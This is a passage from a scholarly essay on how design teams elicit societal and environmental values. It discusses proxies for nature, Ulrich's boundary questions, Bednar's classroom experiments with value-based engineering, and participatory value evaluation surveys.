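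Onora O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, gives a further reason not to base the case for the river on independent values. She argues that it is hard to account for some parts of the natural world with realism about environmental values, utilitarian reasoning or reasoning from rights. Rights, for instance, need a holder, and it is unclear who that is when a company drains a marsh. She thinks obligations cover more, though not everything. People can have a duty not to destroy a marsh even if nothing in it has a right to survive. If she is correct, this is another reason to rely on VBE's duty question when nature is at stake.

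### Consumers and citizens

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the American philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. Few of them had visited it or expected to if it stayed wild. Many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when he asked whether the plan was right, almost all of them condemned it.

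Sagoff argues that people have preferences as consumers, about what is good for them, and judgements as citizens, about what is right for the community. He admits, for example, that he loves his car and hates the bus but votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol and spend the money on public transport. A question addressed to people as consumers doesn't bring out their judgements as citizens, so whoever words the question largely decides whether society's interests appear in the results.

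The wording of a design team's questions also determines whether it addresses people as consumers or as citizens. A person asked "What would you like this app to do?" is addressed as a consumer and is likely to mention speed and price, while a person asked "On what terms should our town allow a service like this?" is addressed as a citizen and might well mention the river. The duty question that Spiekermann and Winkler recommend addresses people as citizens, but in a good deal of ordinary user research, researchers ask only consumer questions. If a workshop produces few environmental values, the reason may be how the team worded its questions.

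Economists have a rival explanation that doesn't require people to have different preferences as consumers and as voters. In 1963 Stephen Marglin pointed out that someone might refuse to save more for future generations on her own and yet vote for a law that made everybody do so. Suppose Anna gets two cents' worth of satisfaction from every euro that anyone leaves to people born in 2090. If she leaves a euro voluntarily, she gives up a euro and gains two cents, so she keeps it. If a law makes a thousand people, including her, leave a euro each, she gives up one euro and gains twenty euros' worth of satisfaction, so she votes for the law with the same preferences that led her to keep her euro.

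This explains the petrol tax well but Mineral King less well, because Sagoff's students objected that the plan was wrong, not that too few others were giving up skiing. Both explanations support much the same advice for a design team, which is to ask participants about rules that would apply to everyone as well as about what they would choose for themselves.

A more serious objection is that people give up nothing when they answer as citizens. It is easy to condemn a ski resort in a seminar, and a participant can call for clean rivers without accepting a slower or more expensive service. The team can reduce this problem by asking whether participants would still want a limit on water use if it added a euro a month to their subscription. This question still asks for a judgement about the common good, but participants know what the limit would cost them.

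### Why few people turn up for a shared interest

People who would answer as good citizens can do so only if they take part in the elicitation. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a common interest tend not to organise. He assumed that everyone in the group enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped to secure it, that helping takes effort or money, and that in a large group one person's help makes little difference. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, and since the others reason the same way, hardly anyone does it. Small groups with a lot at stake are less prone to this problem.

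Suppose a data centre's water use costs each of 100,000 residents €5 a year in lost swimming, fishing and scenery. The operator saves €200,000 a year by not recycling the water. A workshop about the project takes up an afternoon of each attendee's time, which is worth €60 to them, and each extra person who argues for one side raises that side's chance of winning by two percentage points.

| Who gains if one more person attends | Stake per year | Expected gain (2% of the stake) | Cost of attending |
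|---|---|---|---|
| That resident | €5 | €0.10 | €60 |
| All residents together | €500,000 | €10,000 | €60 |
| The operator | €200,000 | €4,000 | €60 |

The operator sends someone and the residents stay at home, although the residents together have more than twice as much at stake as the operator. These figures are invented, but a wide range of other figures would give the same result.

The model depends heavily on the assumption of self-interest, however. If a resident cared about her neighbours' losses even one per cent as much as her own, attending would be worth about €100 to her, and she would go. Olson conceded that his theory was less helpful for philanthropic and religious causes, and the existence of large environmental organisations suggests that many people do care this much. The model still gives a reason to expect that those who attend on the river's behalf will be unusual, and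 the team may be tempted to dismiss them as activists.

A team can also give residents more reason to attend by paying them €60. Once there, they can mention the river with almost no effort. They may not know much about it, since the reasoning that kept them at home also gave them little reason to study hydrology. Payment also doesn't help the fish or people who will be born in 2090, because they can't attend.

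The usual remedy is to have a proxy, such as a non-governmental organisation (NGO) or a public agency, speak for society or nature. If one in a hundred of 100,000 residents gives €10 a year to a river charity, the charity has €10,000 a year, enough to send someone to many workshops. However, a proxy's funding affects what it says. Olson observed that large groups often survive by selling their members something that outsiders don't get. An angling club sells fishing permits, so it speaks for people who want trout and may not mind having fewer herons. A charity that lives on donations has to please donors, who may care more about otters than mussels. A public agency has tax funding and a legal mandate, but it may report to a minister who wants a data centre built.

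Another problem is who authorised the proxy. A member of parliament has authority because constituents voted for her, and she is accountable because they can vote her out. The residents never elected the river charity and can't dismiss it. In *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* (2001), the philosopher John O'Neill raises this problem for small-scale experiments in democracy, such as citizens' panels. These experiments are often presented as representative because they include members of different groups, but those groups have no clear way to authorise their members or hold them to account. For example, a nurse on a panel knows what nursing is like, but other nurses did not choose her to speak for them.

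In a US case over a ski resort planned for the Mineral King valley, the courts had to decide who could sue on nature's behalf. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued to stop the resort. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that a long-standing concern for nature did not give the club standing, and that it had not claimed the resort would affect its own members. The club then amended its suit to mention members who used the valley, which in effect replaced the valley's interest with that of some hikers. Justice William Douglas, who dissented, thought the valley itself should be able to sue, through people who knew it well.

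### Whether nature can be a stakeholder

Douglas drew on the legal scholar Christopher Stone's article "Should Trees Have Standing?" In 1995 the management scholar Mark Starik adapted the title to ask whether trees should have managerial standing, and argued that companies should count non-human nature among their stakeholders. Businesses depend on the natural environment and affect it, and he saw no good reason to reserve the term for parties with political or economic power. He also thought that the human groups who supposedly represent nature did so inadequately.

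Robert Phillips and Joel Reichart replied in 2000 that nature is not a stakeholder. They based their case on the idea of fairness that the philosopher John Rawls applied to cooperative schemes:

1. A company has special obligations to its stakeholders because they and the company take part in a scheme that benefits them all.
2. Only those who can voluntarily accept the benefits of such a scheme can have these obligations or be owed them.
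3. A river cannot accept anything.
4. So a company has no stakeholder obligations to a river.

Phillips and Reichart argue that nature still counts when a company's human stakeholders care about it, and that managers may have moral reasons to protect it that have nothing to do with stakeholders. Phillips and Reichart also object that if everything a company affects is a stakeholder, the word no longer helps managers decide what to attend to.

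The argument from fairness is much less persuasive in design than in business theory. It would also exclude people not yet born, who can't accept anything, and patients whose records end up in a system they have never heard of. Value sensitive design introduced the category of indirect stakeholders so that designers would stop ignoring such people. However, the complaint about usefulness applies to design too, because a team that has listed salmon, rivers and all of humanity as stakeholders still has to decide whose problems to look into first.

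In "Enfranchising the Earth, and its Alternatives" (1996), the political theorist Robert Goodin takes nature's interests seriously without giving nature direct representation. He argues that we can realistically hope for enough people with enough influence to adopt nature's interests as their own. On this view, an angler who truly cares about the fish can partly speak for them in a stakeholder workshop.

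The idea that sympathetic humans can represent nature resembles James Mill's 1820 argument that women did not need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Women's later struggle for the vote showed how wrong he was. Sympathetic humans may likewise misjudge nature's interests, or drop them when they conflict with their own. Letting women speak and vote for themselves was a better arrangement, but this is impossible for a river, so the question is which humans should speak for it.

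Non-humans and future generations cannot authorise anyone to speak for them, and no proxy is accountable to them. John O'Neill argues that someone can still have a claim to speak for them by both knowing their interests and caring about them. A hydrologist who works for the data centre has the knowledge, but the team may doubt that she is free to put the river's interests first. A child who loves otters cares about them but does not know enough about their interests. A biologist who has monitored the river for twenty years and gains nothing from the project has a reasonable claim to both knowledge and care.

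Other experts can check what the biologist knows, but it is harder to check how much she cares. Even two proxies who know and care a great deal may disagree. For example, a biologist may want to poison an invasive fish to save a native one, while an animal welfare group objects on behalf of the fish that would die. Both speak for nature, so a team that hears only one of them will think nature's interests are clearer than they are.

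Some proposals add authorisation by people to the requirements of knowledge and care. Andrew Dobson, another political theorist, suggested in 1996 that environmental organisations could act as an electorate on behalf of future generations and choose representatives for them. One objection is that this would give members of those organisations a second vote. In New Zealand, a 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people speak for it, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The river itself cannot authorise them, but the arrangement prevents the party whose conduct is in question from choosing the proxy alone.

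That last point also applies to companies. A project can bring in ethical expertise by putting a "values advocate" on the design team, a role that *Values and Pragmatic Action* (Manders-Huits and Zimmer, 2009) discusses among the difficulties of influencing technical design. If the advocate is an employee, the company has authorised them and can also dismiss them. If an outside body chose the river's proxy, the river would still have no say in the choice, but the company would find it harder to select someone likely to agree with it.

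### Boundaries and witnesses

Everything so far assumes that the team has noticed the river. The Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to examine how people decide what belongs to a problem and what to leave out. *Critically Systemic Discourse* (Ulrich, 2001) applies it to information systems.

He starts from the fact that no analysis can consider everything, because at some point the team has to stop arguing and build something. Where it stops determines which facts are treated as relevant and whose concerns as part of the problem. Technical expertise can't settle where to stop, since the choice depends on values as well as facts. So every boundary around a system is a judgement, and a layperson is as entitled to challenge it as an engineer.

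Facts, values and boundaries also depend on each other. A team that draws its boundary around a data centre needs to know how much water the building uses. If the team widens the boundary to include the valley, drought upstream and the farms that share the river become relevant too, and it may change its mind about how much water use is acceptable. Ulrich also counts failures of analysis as boundary judgements, so a team that meant to consider the fish but never found any data on them has still excluded them. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, add that being selective is unavoidable, but that acting on a selective picture benefits some parties more than others.

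To bring these judgements into the open, Ulrich proposes twelve questions in four groups. In shortened form they are:

| Source of | Who? | What? | What makes it difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | What is its purpose? | How can anyone tell whether things have improved? |
| Power | Who can change the measure of success? | Which resources do they control? | Which conditions are outside their control? |
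| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | What frees them from the assumptions of those involved? | Whose idea of improvement prevails, and how do people reconcile different ones? |

The first nine of Ulrich's questions concern people involved in the system, and the last three concern those who are affected but not involved. He calls a person who speaks for this second group a witness, and his question about witnesses explicitly mentions the unborn and non-human nature. None of the seven criteria for ranking values in IEEE 7000 concerns who speaks for this group.

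People answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. For the telemedicine start-up, the answer to "who is the witness for society?" was nobody, or at most the patients. If the team thinks the answer ought to be, say, a public health body, the difference between the two answers is what Ulrich calls an unresolved boundary issue.

Of Ulrich's twelve questions, the one about freedom from others' assumptions matters for proxies. Suppose the river's witness agrees to discuss only how many litres the data centre may take. She has then accepted the company's premise that the river is a supply of cooling water. To answer Ulrich's question, the team would have to ask whether she was free to reject that premise.

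Ulrich and Reynolds have used the questions in environmental planning. In Botswana, Reynolds examined projects from the 1990s that claimed to be inclusive because they drew on local people's knowledge, and asked whose interests they had marginalized. In Guyana, many land-use projects affect the Makushi people without involving them. Ulrich and Reynolds worked on software to help the Makushi take part in decisions about their wetlands.

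Ulrich's questions don't depend on everyone's goodwill, unlike the rules of discussion that VBE takes from Habermas. Residents whom a company never invited can use the questions in public, without technical training, to show that the company's claim of improvement rests on a boundary that left them out. This works only for those who can ask questions, so the fish still depend on someone else to ask for them.

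The questions in critical systems heuristics are also demanding. In a comment on *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022), a master's student who had tried them in interviews said that people liked the idea but found the wording hard to use. Ulrich replied that a short version is enough for most people once they understand what each question is for.

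A deeper objection is that the questions don't tell anyone where to set the boundary. Ulrich accepts this, and insists that no method could determine the right one. He treats the choice as a matter of legitimacy, to be left to democratic institutions once everyone can see what each option excludes. But a company's design workshop is not a democratic institution, and someone in it has to choose the witness, which is itself a boundary judgement. If the chief executive chooses, the problem of authorisation arises again.

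Even so, adding the witness question to VBE's value register would make some omissions visible with little extra work. The team would have to name a witness for each party that the system affects but does not involve, so an auditor could see, for example, that the fish downstream had none. The team would still have to identify the affected parties first.

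## Classroom experiments on which values people name

The theoretical arguments suggest that people in a workshop will seldom mention a river or anyone not yet born, but finding out how seldom requires putting VBE's questions to a group of people and counting the answers. Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, did this with 71 master's students of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Sarah Spiekermann, who devised VBE, supervised the dissertation and helped collect and code the data.

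### What the students did

In the winter of 2017, 24 students worked on a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine, and 12 worked on an app for managing couriers who deliver restaurant food by bike. Both products were fictitious but modelled on what Fisher-Price and Foodora were selling. A year later, 35 students, nearly all in pairs, worked on the telemedicine start-up, whose chief executive came to class to present it. The analysis counts each of the 18 telemedicine teams as one participant, for a total of 54.

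The students first heard about six hours of lectures on innovation management and drew up a technology roadmap, a plan of the features and technical capabilities a product will need over the coming years. Some weeks later, after six hours of lectures on ethics, they answered VBE's three questions about the same product, always starting with consequences, then character, then personal principles. They named the value behind each effect they thought of, and also suggested changes to the product.

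Several details of the instructions made environmental answers less likely. The students answered as the company's new product manager, and according to the text about the bear, their task was to make the market work for Fisher-Price. A product manager probably has even less reason than a customer to raise environmental concerns. For the first two products, the question about character asked only about the couriers or the children. The telemedicine teams read a definition of stakeholders as "individuals or organizations" with some claim or interest in the system, which excludes animals such as fish. Their worked examples were about a child's social skills, a child's patience and time with the family, and no step mentioned the environment.

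### How the answers became numbers

The students produced 2,119 ideas, 648 from the roadmaps and 1,471 from the ethical questions. Coders gave each idea a label, such as "privacy", and recorded whether the product would foster or harm it. Of the 185 labels, 114 stood for values or virtues, and the rest for product features (a search engine), emotions (feeling rejected) or personal traits that are not clearly good (curiosity). Of the ideas from the ethical questions, 1,264 (86 per cent) were values or virtues.

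Two research assistants coded the ideas about the bear and the courier app independently. Bednar measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of ideas on which the coders agreed, and *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If two coders agree on 70 per cent of ideas and would agree on 10 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. In the experiments, kappa was 0.69 for the bear and 0.65 for the app, which by the usual convention is substantial agreement. Bednar and her supervisor coded the telemedicine ideas themselves and initially agreed on 81.8 per cent. In every case the coders then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

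Finally, Bednar and her supervisor sorted the value labels into the five dimensions of sustainability, with extra classes for values that belong to two dimensions. Because they sorted labels rather than individual ideas, the social class is only a rough measure of the interests of society at large. "Health" counts as an individual value whether a student was thinking of one patient or of a whole city's air, so some concern for society is counted as individual. The relationship between child and parent, on the other hand, counts as social, although any parent has a strong personal reason to mention it.

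### Mostly individual values

The shares for each question were as follows, in per cent of the value ideas:

| Class of value | Consequences (583 ideas) | Character (386 ideas) | Principles (295 ideas) | All (1,264 ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 49.1 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |
| Social and individual | 4.8 | 34.7 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Economic | 23.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| Social | 9.6 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 10.5 |
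| Technical, including social and technical | 11.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Environmental | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

About half the ideas concerned individuals, whichever question the students answered. Health, privacy, knowledge, happiness, safety and independence made up nearly half of the ideas about individuals.

Bednar stresses that the students named individual values almost five times as often as social ones, and wonders whether this supports the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's complaint that modern moral thinking is individualistic. The comparison leaves out the mixed class, which contains 205 ideas about values such as trust, helpfulness and commitment that people can only practise with others. If these ideas count as social, the social share rises from 10.5 to about 27 per cent.

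The higher figure is better evidence that the students thought about how people treat each other. But when a student writes that doctors may lose patience with their patients, those doctors and patients have the most at stake, and either could raise the point at a workshop. For interests spread thinly over a whole society, 10.5 per cent is more accurate, though it is probably still too high because it includes the child's relationship with its parents. Equality is a better example of a value that belongs to everyone, and more than a quarter of the telemedicine teams named it when asked about their principles.

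The question about principles had seemed the most likely of the three to elicit interests that no participant holds. It partly did so for society. Of the ideas it produced, 16.3 per cent were purely social, the highest share for any of the three questions, and the telemedicine teams named the development of society, which the other two questions had not elicited. It failed to do the same for the environment, with only two environmental ideas out of 295, compared with 11 out of 583 for the question about consequences.

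This isn't a fair test of the question about principles, though, because students answered it last, after a roadmap and two rounds of ethical analysis. In their answers, participants gave an average of only 2.5 value ideas each that they had not already given in an earlier task. That comes to about 135 new ideas out of 295, so more than half were repeats. A student who had written about electronic waste under consequences may have seen no point in writing it again. To test the question fairly, researchers would have to ask it first for some students.

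### Fourteen ideas and nine people

The three shares for environmental values correspond to about 11, one and two ideas, or 14 out of 1,264. About ten of these concerned the bear, four the courier app and none the telemedicine platform.

Bednar's table of frequent values shows that a quarter of the participants named environmental protection in answer to the question about consequences, both for the courier app (three of 12 students) and for the bear (six of 24). The text of her dissertation makes the result sound worse. There she writes that the question brought out only one environmental value, for the app, when someone pictured a greener city with food arriving by bike instead of by car.

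The other tables support these higher figures. For the app, 2.1 per cent of 144 ideas is three ideas, which fits three students with one idea each. For the bear, 3.4 per cent of 234 ideas is eight, which fits six students if one or two of them had more than one idea. "One environmental value" may mean one label, since the coders seem to have put all these ideas under "environmental protection", but that would not explain why the text leaves out the bear.

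At least nine of the 36 students in the first year thought of the environment, yet it made up about one per cent of the ideas. Each of these students had about 22 value ideas, and an environmental one was just one of them. The nine had nothing obvious to gain from mentioning the environment, but they were already in the classroom, so Olson's obstacle to taking part did not apply.

The share of people who name a value matters more to a design team at first, because one mention is enough for an entry in the value register, and somebody then has to decide what to do about it. If each participant in a workshop independently has a 25 per cent chance of naming the environment, the chance that at least one of ten participants does so is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94 per cent.

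Environmental protection may be dropped at the next step if the team picks core values by how often people mention them. Spiekermann and Winkler describe organisations ending up with ten core values or sometimes more. Ranked by how many students named each value under consequences, environmental protection comes thirteenth for the bear, far behind knowledge (83 per cent of students) and privacy (54 per cent). For the courier app, it shares twelfth place with seven other values. A team that kept the top ten would therefore drop it from both products, though keeping 13, as the telemedicine project did, would retain it for the bear.

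The ranking is rough. Merging similar labels, such as the app's two kinds of efficiency, would move the environment up a place or two, and a conscientious Value Lead can keep a value that only a few people named. Still, whether the environment stays on the students' list depends on a cut-off that the team chooses for convenience.

The telemedicine result is harder to interpret. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the students found 54 distinct ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote, so they can't have been short of ideas. A video clinic may have less obvious effects on nature than a toy full of electronics, or the definition of stakeholders may have discouraged the students from considering it. Chance could also have played a part. If 15 per cent of such teams normally named the environment, a group of 18 teams would still include none that did about one time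 in twenty. An automated search found the word "environment" in the telemedicine descriptions, and Bednar lists it among the stakeholders mentioned there. Since the coders found no environmental value, the students may have meant something else by the word, such as a doctor's working environment.

### Ethical questions compared with a product plan

A product team that doesn't use VBE will still have some way of planning, so it is worth asking whether the ethical questions do any better. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compare the answers with the roadmaps that the same students had drawn up first:

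| Measure | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental share of value ideas | 0% | 1.1% |
| Purely social share | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Individual share | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Economic share | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Value ideas per participant | 5.4 | 17.8 further ones |
| Harmful effects per participant | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholders mentioned per participant | 2.3 | 4.9 further ones |

None of the 54 participants put a harmful effect in a roadmap. This result reflects the task more than the people. The roadmap instructions asked what features the product should have, and over half of the ideas were neutral descriptions such as "scheduling function". The ethical instructions asked explicitly for harms. People mostly answer the question they are asked, and a company that plans only with a roadmap never asks about harms.

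Even so, the difference in social ideas is large. The roadmaps contained about seven purely social ideas, and the ethical answers about 133. "Society" or "the public" appeared in the ethical answers for all three products but in none of the roadmaps. The environmental comparison is much weaker because it rests on so few ideas. If 1.1 per cent of the 291 value ideas in the roadmaps had been environmental, that would have been about three ideas, and the difference between three and none could easily be luck.

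Every student also did the roadmap first. By the time they reached the ethical questions, they had heard six more hours of lectures and had known the product for weeks. The ethical questions also gave them three rounds to come up with ideas, while the roadmap gave them one. Bednar and Spiekermann excluded ideas that a student had already had in an earlier task from most of their comparisons. This prevents double counting, but it can't remove the benefit of practice. They acknowledge that the order was not random and ask readers to treat the statistical tests with caution.

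More ideas are not necessarily better ideas. One student worried that the bear might come between children and their parents, and proposed that it interview the child about the parents. If the child's answers were too short, the bear would ask the parents to spend more time with their child. The coding counts the worry as a recognised value and the remedy as a product idea.

Naming a harm also did little to change the students' decisions. The telemedicine teams found roughly equal numbers of harmful and beneficial effects, yet nearly three quarters of their decisions about the original design favoured investing in it, sometimes on the grounds that new technology would turn out well. Bednar calls this a pro-technology bias and suspects that the chief executive's visit contributed to it. If people set aside harms to patients that they have just written down, they would probably set aside harm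 to a river at least as easily.

Another Viennese dissertation, Winkler's *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023), gives some reason to doubt that more values lead to more of everything else. In its experiment, participants who derived system requirements from values, as IEEE 7000 defines the term, produced fewer functional requirements (statements of what the system should do) than those who started from goals or user requirements. Building the same software in parallel under different methods would be the proper way to compare them, and far better than counting ideas on a worksheet, but Winkler remarks that nobody had yet done so.

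### Do lists help or hinder?

Bednar argues against relying on lists of values, though a list that includes the environment would be the obvious remedy when open questions bring out so little about it. She supports this by comparing her students' answers with a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 11 recurring themes, including privacy, fairness, dignity and sustainability. The students had covered 31 of the 33 combinations of theme and product, missing only transparency for the bear and environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform. She concludes that an elicitation guided by ethical theories will also find the important values on the lists.

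The comparison is lenient towards the students. A theme counts as covered if any participant named any matching label, so a value that one student in 24 mentioned counts as much as one that everyone mentioned. Some matches are also loose. "Durability" falls under sustainability, for instance, but a student who wants a durable bear may not be thinking of the environment. Even so, 18 teams named nothing related to the environment, whereas a list of values would have presented it to every team.

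The comparison does show that a list of general principles leaves out a lot. Students asked whether children with a constant digital companion would lose their courage, and whether couriers would lose their ambition for lack of human contact. No such list would have led a team to these worries. The question about character brought out 44 of the 47 virtues in the data by itself. However, the students could easily picture the people affected, which may explain why open questions work well for effects on people but poorly for effects on rivers.

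Spiekermann and Winkler also object that a list narrows what people notice. In their exercise with the fashion shop's app, the students who put privacy first had read a list, while those who put helpfulness first had visited the shop instead. They give no group sizes, and a proper test would need two more groups, one that read the list and visited the shop and one that did neither. If the students who did both still put privacy first, the list would be the likely cause. If they put helpfulness first, talking to elderly customers would have mattered more.

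Bednar's data suggest that people would have thought of privacy even without the list. Her instructions contained no list of values, yet for every product at least half of the participants named privacy under consequences. At least a third named productivity or profit, which she attributes to their business studies. Everybody comes to a workshop with some values already in mind, from the news or from their training.

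By that reasoning, the environment should have come up more often, since it was also in the news in 2017. Bednar finds the result meagre for this reason. Perhaps the students knew about climate change but did not connect it with software. People who have since read about the electricity and water that data centres use might make that connection more easily, so the figures may be somewhat out of date.

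### How far to trust the results

Spiekermann and Winkler report that "each stakeholder" in three case studies identified 16 to 19 values on average. This range matches Bednar's averages for the three products, which suggests that the stakeholders were her students and that each telemedicine "stakeholder" was a team of two. No one took part as a courier, child or patient. The students had solid training in business and computing, and many had probably worked in companies, but they were imagining other people's concerns. A courier would know things about the app that a student would not think of.

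Using students as participants matters less for the environment than one might expect. A river has no representative in most workshops, so a design team needs to know how often people with no stake in it will mention it unprompted, and students can show that as well as patients can. The result applies only to meetings without someone to speak for the environment, since a biologist or someone from a river charity would certainly have raised the subject.

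The choice of products probably lowered the figures too. A toy, a delivery app and a video clinic all serve individuals, so people asked about them understandably think of individuals. A system that advises a city on where to build would presumably lead people to name more values concerning society and nature. The students came from many countries, but all were studying at one Austrian university. Bednar suggests repeating the task in more collectivist cultures to see whether the emphasis on individuals persists.

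Spiekermann was testing her own method, and Bednar and Spiekermann report that the students got credit for the work and later sat an exam on it. The students therefore had good reason to complete every part of the exercise, which casts some doubt on the large number of value ideas, the result most favourable to VBE. The lack of environmental ideas is more credible, because the researchers published it even though it was unwelcome to them.

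Bednar offers two explanations for this result. The ethical theories behind the questions may focus too much on human beings, or the instructions may have been poorly worded. Her study can't separate the two, but she proposes changes that could. One is to add "and the environment" to the question about harms and benefits, and another is to make the environment a fixed stakeholder in every project, so that the team has to consider it whoever takes part. She also suggests asking which values matter for "the long-term interaction and coexistence of people". This might well bring out more values concerning society and future generations, but it would probably do little to bring out environmental values, since it mentions only people.

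Testing the first of these changes would require more students than she had. If the extra words raised the share of people who name the environment from 25 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 58 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. She had 24 students for the bear and 12 for the app.

Researchers would also need a better measure than the number of mentions, because participants told to think about the environment can just write "environmental protection" and move on. Counting specific effects would be more informative, and engineers can act on a specific problem such as a battery that can't be replaced. Bednar thinks her students could have raised the electronic waste from a toy bear that no longer works and the emissions from its AI features. Researchers could then follow such effects through the ranking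 to see whether values prompted by the question last any longer than those participants thought of themselves.

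## Surveys and public consultations as a measure of society's values

Bednar's students showed what people in a classroom think of unprompted, but they were not a sample of any public. A survey can recruit such a sample. It also removes much of the obstacle Olson described, because people answer at home in half an hour and are usually paid, so those with a small stake take part alongside the activists. But somebody still has to decide which options respondents can choose between, and can leave a river out of them.

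Another weakness of ordinary opinion polls, and of Sagoff's question about the ski resort, is that respondents can state a preference without giving anything up. Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is a survey method that makes respondents choose within a limited budget, so they have to give up some of one thing to get more of another.

### Choosing under a budget

*Participatory value evaluation for the evaluation of flood protection schemes* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) describes the first use of PVE, for the Dutch infrastructure ministry. Dikes at four places along the river Waal did not meet the safety standards. At each place the ministry could build up the dikes, or strengthen them less and give the river room to flood safely. The two options protect people equally well. Making room for the river is better for wildlife and recreation but costs more.

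The survey went roughly as follows:

1. Officials listed options that they were really considering. Respondents had to pick one of the two solutions at each place, and could add any of six other projects, such as an extra motorway lane.
2. Respondents saw what each option would cost and do, including its effects on biodiversity, travel times and households that might have to move.
3. They put together a package for at most €700 million. Any money left over went to the next year's budget. In one version they could also change taxes, at €1 per household for every €8 million.
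4. They explained their choices in writing.
5. The researchers estimated from all the packages how much weight people gave to each effect.

Making room for the river at all four places costs about €530 million at the middle of the price ranges, which leaves too little in the budget to widen the motorway.

In all, 2,900 people took part. At each of the four places, most of those who made their own choice preferred the more expensive, nature-friendly solution. About 40 per cent chose it everywhere, while 7 or 8 per cent chose plain dikes everywhere. The main reasons for choosing the nature-friendly solution were biodiversity and recreation. Respondents could also let a civil servant or an academic decide, and between 14 and 21 per cent did so, although this reduced their fee.

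This result is very different from that of Bednar's experiments, where one per cent of the ideas were environmental, but the two are compatible. Few people think of nature when they come up with values themselves, but many will pay for it when they see it listed with a price. Nature was among the options here because the ministry had to decide about a river. Several respondents complained that they could not see how officials had selected the projects, and some wanted a say in the selection.

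Organisers can let citizens help decide which options a survey offers. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, a 2024 paper on a Dutch energy survey, describes how the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân drew up six policy options in consultation with 45 citizens. Then 1,376 people each divided 100 points among the options. Consulting citizens first can add options the organisers missed, but only if one of those consulted thinks of them.

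In a Dutch survey on home heating, described in *How to build a campfire* (2026), participants first divided 45 points among nine statements without any constraint, and then made choices that had consequences. Those who gave the most points to low costs for users still mostly chose individual heating solutions, which cost more. The values that people endorse without having to give anything up are therefore a weak guide to what they will sacrifice for them.

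### Estimating weights from packages

Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2024), in *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation*, set out how to get from packages to weights. Suppose that a respondent has 10 credits to spend on a planned data centre. A cooling system that spares the river costs 6 credits, faster replies cost 3 and an extra language costs 5. She buys the cooling system and keeps 4 credits. The researchers would conclude that:

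- credit for credit, the cooling system is worth at least as much to her as the credits she kept;
- faster replies are worth less to her than those credits, because she could have afforded them;
- the extra language is worth no more to her per credit than the cooling system. She could not afford both, so her choice reveals nothing more about it.

One such package says little, but thousands of them narrow down the weights. In the model, the value of project *j* to person *n* is

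Ψ<sub>nj</sub> = exp(δ<sub>j</sub> + X<sub>nj</sub>β − ε<sub>nj</sub>)

Here X<sub>nj</sub> contains the effects that the survey showed for the project, β contains the weights of those effects, and ε<sub>nj</sub> is a random term. The constant δ<sub>j</sub> covers whatever else attracts people to the project. For example, in the flood survey some respondents liked the look of a wider river, and others wanted the north of the country to get its share of road projects. The researchers choose the values of β and δ that make the observed packages most probable. Different respondents see slightly different figures for the same project, which helps separate the weight of biodiversity from that of cost.

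The estimates then go into a measure of social welfare for each package *p*:

E[SU<sub>p</sub>] = Σ<sub>g</sub> Q<sub>g</sub> · E[U<sub>pg</sub>]

Q<sub>g</sub> is the number of households in group *g*, and U<sub>pg</sub> is what the package is worth to one of them. Because the sum includes only existing households, fish and people born in 2090 count only to the extent that people alive today choose to spend money on them.

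Such spending can be considerable. Mouter and colleagues estimated an 86 per cent chance that making room for the river at Gendtse Waard, one of the four places, would improve welfare, compared with 31 per cent for the motorway lane. However, respondents gave up the lane only in an on-screen exercise, not in real life.

Giving every household equal weight can also disadvantage the few that are most affected. At Oosterhout, between one and 30 households might have had to move to make room for the river. A national sample would rarely include any of them and could easily outvote them. The researchers recruited 937 respondents from the area around the Waal, whose choices differed little from those of the country as a whole, but people living near the river did not necessarily face losing their homes.

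### From stakeholders' concerns to survey options

PVE came from public policy, and an Australian project adapted it to the design of technology. *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages before the survey. The researchers used Ulrich's heuristics to decide whom to consult, and gave priority to people affected by military systems over those who build or buy them. They invited 18 people to an interview, and seven accepted. They asked the seven about threats to Australia in the broadest sense, because they reasoned that a threat reveals which values are at stake. All seven were concerned about climate change.

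Next, 17 people joined a group decision room, an anonymous discussion on a shared computer screen. They met online for two hours, using the names of fruits and animals as pseudonyms so that rank and personality would matter less. They listed threats, proposed autonomous systems that might help against them, and named 51 values that such systems should respect. They worked mainly on three systems: a drone that plants trees, a drone that drops bombs, and an unmanned vessel that clears mines. Protecting marine life was one of the values they considered important for the mine-clearing vessel.

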